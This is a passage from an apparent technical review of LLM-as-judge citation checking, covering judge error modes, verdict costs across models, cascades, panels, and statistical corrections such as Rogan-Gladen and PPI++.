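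Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges remain vulnerable, and their results show that a larger model isn't necessarily safer. But GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. Training a model to reason also seems to help, judging by the two versions of Qwen3-30B. Prompting a model to reason is less reliable. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o's loss on SciQ shrank from 22 to 18 points with plausible swaps but grew from 49 to 66 points with random ones. A firmer instruction to follow the reference cut the loss with random swaps to 34 points.

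*Task Matters* (2025) reports a milder version of the same problem. When judging whether answers matched a reference, GPT-4o agreed with people with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between people. In the disagreements the researchers inspected, GPT-4o tended to rely on its own knowledge. They warn that the bias may be worse in GPT-5.2, but they infer this from how it answers questions when a text conflicts with its memory. Lee and colleagues' direct test of GPT-5 as a judge suggests the opposite.

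Neither study tests citations. A reference answer is a few words long and the judge is told to treat it as correct, whereas a cited page can be long, unclear or wrong. The citation verifier study can't fill this gap, because most of its planted errors are false as well as unsupported by the source. A judge that never read the calculus textbook could still reject the claim that a Taylor series is finite. The high rejection rates for altered claims therefore don't prove that the judges relied on the sources.

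Research agents often make a different kind of error, in which a sentence agrees with something the agent was given but a citation is missing or incomplete. In AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia, Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in the final report to the agent that assembles it. Only about 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were these citation errors. A judge that checked only whether such a sentence sounded true would pass it.

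To separate what a judge already knows from what it reads in the source, a test needs all four combinations of true and false claims with supporting and unsupporting sources. The student's notes that call a Taylor series finite are an example of one of the rare combinations, in which the claim is false but the source supports it. If a judge's verdicts followed the source equally well in all four groups, its own knowledge would not explain why it misses bad evidence.

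### The judge takes relevance for support

Most of the evidence here comes from reading judges' mistakes. In Verma's legal test, models accepted a page because it was on the right topic. Thakur and colleagues saw GPT-4o label a passage "partial support" when it shared only a theme with the sentence being checked. GPT-4o also failed to distinguish related terms, such as police and security specialists.

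The citation verifier study is evidence against a strong form of this explanation, in which judges can't tell a relevant source from one that supports the claim. Its gold labels mark at least 380 sources as relevant but not supporting the claim. A judge that couldn't tell the difference would have accepted nearly all of them. GPT-5.4-mini, the most lenient judge, accepted 71 bad citations in total, which is at most 19% of those 380. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 12, or at most 3%.

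A likely reason for the difference is that many of the altered claims contradict their source, while Verma's pages usually didn't address the point. A judge can find a contradiction in the text, but when the page doesn't address the claim, the judge has to detect that support is missing and can easily mistake a related statement for it. Goo and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the same threshold missed far more bad citations when the passage was on the right topic. Their two sets were also labeled differently, so this is not quite a controlled experiment.

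A better test would pair each claim with three passages that don't support it: one off topic, one on topic but with no evidence either way, and one that contradicts the claim. If the judge accepted the second passage no more often than the first, relevance would not be what misleads the judge.

Explanations based on a judge's own account of its verdict also call for caution. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three experienced data scientists checked the critiques that judges wrote about customer-support and coding agents. For each step that a judge had flagged, they decided whether the judge was right about the error, right about the place but wrong about the reason, or wrong to flag the step. They agreed well on a sample that all three labelled (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect).

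The judges were GPT-OSS-120B, with low and high reasoning effort, and Qwen3-235B. More reasoning effort improved agreement with the annotators. The strongest judge agreed with them on about 88% of error locations but only 65% of reasons. If both figures are shares of all its flags, it found a real error but explained it badly in about 23% of them.

*Counsel* can't show why judges miss errors, because the annotators reviewed only steps that a judge had flagged. The judges also had a harder task, since they saw the trajectory only up to the step in question, while the annotators saw how it ended. But the result means that a judge's rationale may not be the real basis for its verdict. Changing the source and checking whether the verdict changes gives better evidence of that basis than the judge's explanation does.

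### Support needs inference or comes from several passages

Some claims follow from a source without appearing in it. One TREC answer said that Taylor Swift's relationship with Taylor Lautner, when she was 20 and he was 17, was controversial because of the age difference. The cited article gave both ages and said that the relationship was possibly illegal in many states, but the quoted passage didn't use the word "controversial". Thakur and colleagues considered this full support, while GPT-4o labeled it partial support.

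If a developer accepts only full support, such a verdict counts as a false alarm. The explanation therefore fits the citation verifier study, where judges rejected many good citations, better than it fits REFLECT. But Leung and colleagues don't divide the good citations by how much inference they require, so the link is a conjecture backed by a few inspected examples.

The TREC results can't show how well judges combine sources either, because the human judges and GPT-4o looked only at the first passage cited for each sentence. A sentence that needed two passages could be rated partially supported at best.

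Hirsch and colleagues offer indirect evidence that scattered support leads to errors. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences, while the AI-Q agent that summarised all the documents from a search made them in 62%. These figures measure the agents' mistakes rather than the judge's, and the agents ran on different models. But part of the gap could come from the judge, which also had to find support across more documents and would have counted any support it overlooked as the agent's mistake.

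Splitting a claim into parts might help, because the judge could then check each part against the passage that supports it. But it could also hurt when the claim requires inference. "He was 25 when the album came out" depends on his birth date and the album's release date, and checking each date separately leaves out the subtraction. Giving one judge the same compound claims whole and in parts, with the same sources, would show whether splitting helps. This explanation would be wrong if supported claims that need inference or several passages caused no more false alarms than claims that a source states outright.

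### The scale is too coarse

Landesberg's controlled experiment on chatbot answers provides evidence that separate scores can hide differences a judge can detect, though the task was different.

The explanation applies only where researchers compare scores. It may account for much of REFLECT's low scores, but not for the bad page numbers that GPT-5.4 missed in Verma's test or the good citations that judges rejected in the citation verifier study. In both studies, each citation got its own verdict, so no tie could hide an error.

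For REFLECT, the missing tie rates would be enough to show whether a finer scale would help, without a new experiment. If few of a judge's failures were ties, it would help little.

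## What a reliable verdict costs, and how to choose a judge model

A developer can often reduce a judge's errors by paying for a more expensive model, more calls or human checks. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the price of a verdict and the consequences of a wrong one.

### The price of a verdict

If *N* is the number of claim-source pairs, *k* the number of calls for each pair, *t* the tokens in a call and *p* the price per million tokens, the judge's bill in dollars is:

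$$\text{bill} = N \times k \times \frac{t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Suppose a developer wants to check 12,000 pairs, which is 240 reports with 50 citations each. The judge makes one call per pair, reading 6,000 tokens and writing 300 each time. The total is 72 million input tokens and 3.6 million output tokens.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the job would cost $360, or 3 cents a pair. In October, Google listed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at $0.25 and $1.50, which would bring the cost to $23.40, or about a fifth of a cent a pair. The table includes some other current models, with OpenAI's prices from September.

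| Model | Price in | Price out | 12,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $900 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $720 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $360 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $180 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $180 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $3.75 | $68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1.50 | $23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $9 |
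| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $9 |

These figures are rough, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Prices also change quickly. Google will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027.

Reasoning can raise the cost a lot. Google's output price also applies to the reasoning tokens a model generates before it answers. If Gemini 3.8 Flash generated 2,000 reasoning tokens before each 300-token verdict, the job would cost $158 instead of $68. OpenAI also warns that higher reasoning effort can raise the total cost even though the price per token stays the same.

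The cost also depends on the length of the source. Anthropic estimates that an average web page has about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF about 125,000. Checking one claim against a whole paper would cost about 51 cents with Opus 5.5 and 6 cents with Haiku 5.5. Haiku's prices are five times as high for prompts over 100,000 tokens, so on long papers Opus costs only 8 times as much as Haiku, compared with 40 times in the table.

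All three providers halve their prices for batch jobs, which suits an evaluation that can wait for its results. They also charge less for text the model has recently processed (prompt caching), which helps when several claims cite the same page. If ten claims shared a 5,500-token page, caching would cut the cost of judging them with Opus 5.5 from 30 cents to about 12 cents.

Caching works only if the prompts begin with the same text, so the page has to come before the claim. The prompts Leung and colleagues published put the claim first, so a developer who copied them would lose this discount.

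A judge that searches the web costs more. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 searches, so five searches for one claim cost 5 cents, more than the Opus verdict itself. Huang and colleagues reported a cost of $1.16 per claim for DeepFact-Eval, and at that rate 12,000 claims would cost about $13,900. Paying a person $30 an hour to check the same claims, at 12 minutes each, would cost $72,000.

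### Adding the cost of errors

The bill leaves out what happens after a wrong verdict. A false alarm costs someone the time to recheck a citation, while a false acceptance may cost nothing or may embarrass a publisher. Let *g* be the share of citations that are good, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false alarm rate. If each false acceptance costs *A* and each false alarm costs *R*, a judge that charges *c* per pair really costs:

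$$c + (1-g)\,a\,A + g\,r\,R$$

To compare two judges, we need their error rates as well as their prices. Leung and colleagues found that a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite passed 9.6% of bad citations and rejected 19.1% of good ones. None of the studies covered here tested Opus 5.5 on citations, so in the next table we assume it has the same error rates as Claude Opus 4.6, which passed 2.9% of bad citations and rejected 32.2% of good ones in the same test. We also assume that 60% of citations are good and that each false alarm costs $2, or four minutes of someone's time at $30 an hour.

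| 12,000 pairs | Opus 5.5 (assumed error rates) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's bill | $360 | $23 |
| Good citations rejected (of 7,200) | 2,317 | 1,377 |
| Cost of rechecking them | $4,633 | $2,755 |
| Bad citations passed (of 4,800) | 141 | 462 |

Rechecking good citations that a judge wrongly flags costs far more than running either judge. Opus costs $2,215 more overall but catches 321 more bad citations, so it is worth the extra money if missing each of those would cost more than about $6.90. About $1 of that $6.90 comes from Opus's higher price, and the rest comes from rechecking its extra false alarms.

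For a dear judge *D* and a cheap judge *C*, the break-even cost of a false acceptance is:

$$A^{*} = \frac{c_D - c_C + g\,(r_D - r_C)\,R}{(1-g)\,(a_C - a_D)}$$

It rises quickly as bad citations become rarer, because the stricter judge then has fewer errors to catch and more good citations to reject.

| Share of citations that are good | False alarms cost nothing | $2 each | $6 each |
|---|---|---|---|
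| 60% | $1.05 | $6.90 | $19 |
| 80% | $2.10 | $18 | $49 |
| 90% | $4.20 | $39 | $110 |

These amounts are only as reliable as the error rates used to calculate them, and the false alarm rates come from just 115 good citations. A newer Opus may also reject fewer good citations than Opus 4.6 did. Opus costs 2.8 cents more per pair than the cheap judge. If the newer model made fewer errors of both kinds and every error cost $2, it would cover that difference by making one fewer error in every 71 pairs.

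When a person deals with the judge's errors, the developer should choose a model mainly by its error rates and compare prices only when those rates are close. Price matters more when nobody reviews the verdicts and each verdict has little effect, as in training.

### Does a dearer judge make fewer errors?

*Time to REFLECT* found that more expensive settings usually scored higher, while Leung and colleagues found that price didn't predict accuracy. The two results are compatible because the extra money paid for different things in each study.

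REFLECT's cost trend combines the effects of more expensive models and more expensive methods. Leung and colleagues gave every judge the same prompts and number of calls, so costs differed mainly because of model prices.

REFLECT's main test also kept the method fixed, and a more expensive model was reliably better only on tool use. On reports, the method made a bigger difference than the model. GPT-5.4 gained 17 points when it judged one passage with a rubric instead of judging the whole report. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the best of the other 13 judges would have gained less than 10 points. Part of the 17-point gain probably came from being shown the right passage, but the comparison still suggests trying a better procedure before a more expensive model. Fifteen calls to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cost about as much as one call to Opus 5.5.

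Leung and colleagues' result also depends on the measure. Across their eight judges, the rank correlation between cost and kappa on support is 0.52, because the two most expensive models have the two highest kappas. With so few judges, a correlation of that size could be due to chance. The correlation between cost and balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the test's unusual mix of citations, is −0.02.

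### Small verifiers and panels

One way to spend less is to train a small model only to check claims against sources. In *MiniCheck* (2024), Tang, Laban and Durrett trained a model with 770 million parameters on synthetic examples. It performed about as well as GPT-4 at roughly 1/400 of the cost.

More recent results are similar. In Goo and colleagues' test, a verifier with 3 billion parameters and a classifier separated good citations from bad about as well as GPT-4o. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, so neither result shows that a small verifier can match a judge from late 2026.

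The financial case for small, specialised verifiers is also weaker than it was in 2024. A general model can now check 12,000 pairs for $9, so a specialised one can't save more than $9 on that job. A specialised model could still be worthwhile for a training run with millions of verdicts, or for documents that can't leave a company's own computers.

A panel of cheap judges is another option. GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5-mini together cost about a tenth as much as Claude Opus 4.6 in Leung and colleagues' study. The paper doesn't report a vote among these three, but their separate error rates give an idea of what one could achieve:

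| Judge | False acceptances | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Panel, if its members' errors are independent | 0.8% | 25% |
| Panel, if its members' errors overlap completely | 4.9% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 2.9% | 32% |

If the judges' errors overlap completely, the vote does no better than the panel's middle-ranked judge on each kind of error. The actual result probably falls between the two cases, since other studies found that judges share many errors. The panel might match Opus for much less money, but a developer would have to test that on labelled citations. Adding judges merely because they are cheap is risky, since weak models pulled down strong ones in Hossain and colleagues' mixed panel.

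### Batching and cheaper models

*Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents* (Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a developer could save by combining criteria in one call and switching to a cheaper model. The study came from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, and Harvey, a legal AI company. An agent completed 40 legal tasks, and judges checked its work against 2,348 criteria, or about 59 per task.

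Putting all of a task's criteria into one call made judging about ten times cheaper, but agreement with the reference labels fell for every model. The saving is less than 59-fold because the judge still reads every criterion and writes every verdict.

Claude Opus 4.7 produced those labels by judging one criterion at a time. A false pass is therefore a criterion that a judge passed and Opus failed, even if Opus was wrong.

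| Judge | False passes, one criterion per call | False passes, all criteria in one call |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, revised prompt | 9.5% | 14.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 34.7% |

Trivedy and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek is 60 to 1,000 times cheaper than frontier judges at scale. They recommend it for training because it agreed closely enough with Opus. GPT-5.5, a frontier model, matched only 95.7% of Opus's labels, so part of DeepSeek's apparent error may be ordinary disagreement over vague criteria.

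DeepSeek's main fault was passing work that was related to a criterion but didn't meet every part of it. The revised prompt made it treat each criterion as a checklist. The improvement was small, and the researchers don't mention testing the prompt on new tasks, where the improvement may be even smaller.

Haiku's results show that a judge's error rate on one task may not apply to another. It passed only 10% of the bad citations in Leung and colleagues' test, but nearly half of the failed legal criteria. A developer who chose it for legal work based on the citation results would have greatly underestimated its error rate.

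For citations, it is natural to batch all the claims that cite the same page. Relevance and support could also be judged in one call, which would nearly halve the input. Leung and colleagues suggest this, but they used separate calls and leave open how batching affects accuracy.

### Escalating the doubtful cases

If the cheap judge in a cascade costs *c*₁, the dear one *c*₂, and the cheap one escalates a share *e* of items, the average cost per item is:

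$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

Judging all 12,000 pairs with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and escalating a fifth of them to Opus 5.5 would cost about $95. This cascade costs less than Opus alone unless it escalates more than 93% of the pairs. Saving money is therefore easy. It is harder to ensure that Flash-Lite's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong, which matters because its confident errors are not escalated to Opus.

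*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) turned this into a method with a guarantee. The developer chooses a level of agreement with people, and the method accepts a judge's verdict only when the judge's confidence is high enough to meet that level. Otherwise it passes the item to a stronger model, and some items may never get a verdict. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, a cascade of models that included the small Mistral-7B guaranteed more than 80% agreement and gave a verdict on almost 80% of the items.

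Any comparison of the two should account for the remaining fifth, because GPT-4 answered every item and the cascade could leave out the hardest ones. Jung and colleagues measured agreement on which answer people prefer, so a developer would have to set a new confidence threshold for citations. HALLMARK's cascade for checking references sent a similar share (21%) to its second stage.

Disagreement between two judges can replace confidence as the signal for human review. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet review 150 agent runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. The judges disagreed on 74. People reviewed all of these, plus 30 of the runs on which the judges agreed, since two judges can make the same mistake. In total, people reviewed 69% of the runs. The judges had to choose the type of failure as well as the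 verdict, which gave them more ways to disagree than a yes-or-no question would.

A developer can also escalate based on the first judge's verdict, sending Opus 5.5 only the citations that Flash-Lite passes and counting a citation as good only if both accept it. At the error rates used above, with 60% of citations good, the job costs about $212. At most 2.9% of bad citations get through, which is the rate for Opus alone. But the false alarm rate is between 32% and 51%, because either judge can reject a good citation.

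Reviewing only the rejections costs about $195 and keeps false alarms at or below 19%, but it can't catch any of the bad citations that Flash-Lite passed.

### Correcting a biased judge with human labels

Someone who only wants to know what share of an agent's citations are good doesn't need every verdict to be right. If people label a sample, the developer can estimate the judge's error rates and correct its overall pass rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If θ is the true share of good citations, *t* the share of good citations that the judge passes and *f* its false acceptance rate, the judge's pass rate is:

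$$p = t\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

Solving for θ gives:

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{t - f}$$

Suppose a judge passes 78% of an agent's citations. In the human sample, it passes 95% of good citations and 40% of bad ones. The true share of good citations is then (0.78 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 69%, which is nine points lower than the judge's pass rate.

The correction doesn't show which citations are bad, and it increases uncertainty because any error in the measured pass rate is divided by *t* − *f*, here 0.55. In SkillTV-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tools passed 81% of successes and 67% of failures, so *t* − *f* was 0.14 and a one-point error in its pass rate would become about seven points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *t* and *f* are this close.

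The error rates are uncertain too. Suppose people label a random 200 citations, and the judge has checked so many others that its pass rate is known almost exactly. By a standard approximation, the corrected estimate in the example has a margin of error of about 8 points. The correction removes the judge's bias, but the developer would get a smaller margin of error, 6.4 points, by ignoring the judge and counting the good citations among the 200.

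*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reduces this problem by choosing how many good and bad items to label. In the example, the best choice would be 100 of each, but the margin would still be about 7.6 points.

A newer method, PPI++, gets a more precise estimate from the same labels. It starts with the share of good citations in the human sample, then compares the judge's pass rate on that sample with its pass rate on all the citations. If the judge's pass rate is lower on the sample, the sample was probably a bit worse than average, so the method raises the estimate. In the example, this reduces the margin to about 5 points.

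*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out one advantage of the older correction. A developer comparing ten agents could measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for all ten, while PPI++ needs labelled citations from each agent. Reuse works only if the judge's error rates are the same for every agent.

Error rates can also differ between kinds of citation, such as web pages and long PDFs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of its correction that handles such groups separately, but each group then needs its own labels.

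### How many labels a judge can save

When the judge has checked many more items than people have, the share of human labels that PPI++ saves is the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones:

$$\text{share saved} = \frac{(t-f)^2\,\theta\,(1-\theta)}{p\,(1-p)}$$

In the example this is 38%, so the judge and 200 labels together are as precise as about 320 labels without a judge.

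In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

To see where the half comes from, suppose a model and its judge both answer yes-or-no questions with 99% accuracy and make independent errors, and the judge marks the model right whenever their answers match. About half of the mismatches are the judge's mistakes. The formula gives a saving of 49% in this case and 39% when both are 90% accurate. The saving approaches 50% as both become more accurate.

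The limit matters most for evaluating the newest models, since they may be better than any available judge. It may not apply to citations, because checking a claim against a page can be easier than finding the right page and writing the claim.

Even so, the judges in Leung and colleagues' study wouldn't do much better. If 60% of citations were good, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would save 49% of the labels and GPT-OSS-120B 28%. An easier question helps more. A judge with an error rate of 5.3% on both good and bad items, roughly Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate on RuVerBench's reports, would save almost 80%.

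### Choosing a judge for each use

All these calculations need the judge's error rates on the developer's own material, and measuring them can cost more than running the judge. Estimating a false acceptance rate near 10% to within 5 points takes about 140 bad citations. If one citation in ten is bad, a person would have to label 1,400 randomly chosen citations to find that many, which would cost $8,400 at 12 minutes each. Planting errors in good citations is cheaper, but it works only if the planted errors resemble the agent's real ones. The developer should repeat the test when the provider announces a change to the model, and occasionally even when it doesn't.

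For ranking systems, a cheap judge with high balanced accuracy is usually the best choice, because judging more citations can make up for random errors. At the measured error rates, with 60% of citations good, GPT-OSS-120B needs about 1.75 times as many citations as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to measure a gap between systems equally precisely, but it cost a little over half as much per verdict, so the total cost is about the same. Claude Opus 4.6 needs 1.2 times as many citations as Flash-Lite and would cost about 32 times as much overall.

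This assumes that extra reports are cheap to produce. More citations don't help if the judge is biased towards one of the systems. A developer should avoid judges from the same family as the models being ranked, or at least have people label a sample from each system.

A judge selecting the best of several reports should compare them directly, since separate scores often tie. Comparing every pair among four 7,100-token reports, in both orders, takes 12 calls and costs about 75 cents with Opus 5.5. These comparisons don't check the reports' evidence. Having Flash-Lite check 50 citations in each report would add 39 cents. If its errors were independent, Flash-Lite would correctly rank a report with 60% good citations above one with 50% about five times out of six, and it would be right about 98% of the time if the gap were 20 points. This check is therefore better at eliminating poorly sourced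 reports than at choosing between similar ones.

Training needs far more verdicts. A run of 500 steps, with 512 answers per step and 20 claims per answer, needs 5.1 million, which would cost about $10,000 with Flash-Lite and $154,000 with Opus 5.5. A cheap judge is the practical choice, but it must rarely make either kind of error and must not consistently pass any particular kind of bad citation. Regrading a random 1% of the verdicts with Opus would cost about $1,500 and could reveal such a weakness before the run ends.

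Before publication, a report has few citations to check and an error may have serious consequences, so the price of the judge hardly matters. Checking 50 citations with Opus 5.5 costs $1.50. If five are bad, a judge with Opus 4.6's error rates would miss a bad citation in about one report out of seven, compared with one in every two or three at Flash-Lite's rates. At Opus 4.6's rates, the judge would also flag about 19 citations, 14 or 15 of them good, and a person would need over an hour to check all 19 at four minutes each.

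Neither judge would detect that a cited study was out of date. Using a judge that searches for its own evidence to check the ten claims that matter most to the report's conclusions would add about $12 at DeepFact-Eval's price. A person should still read the sources for those claims, including claims that every judge has passed.
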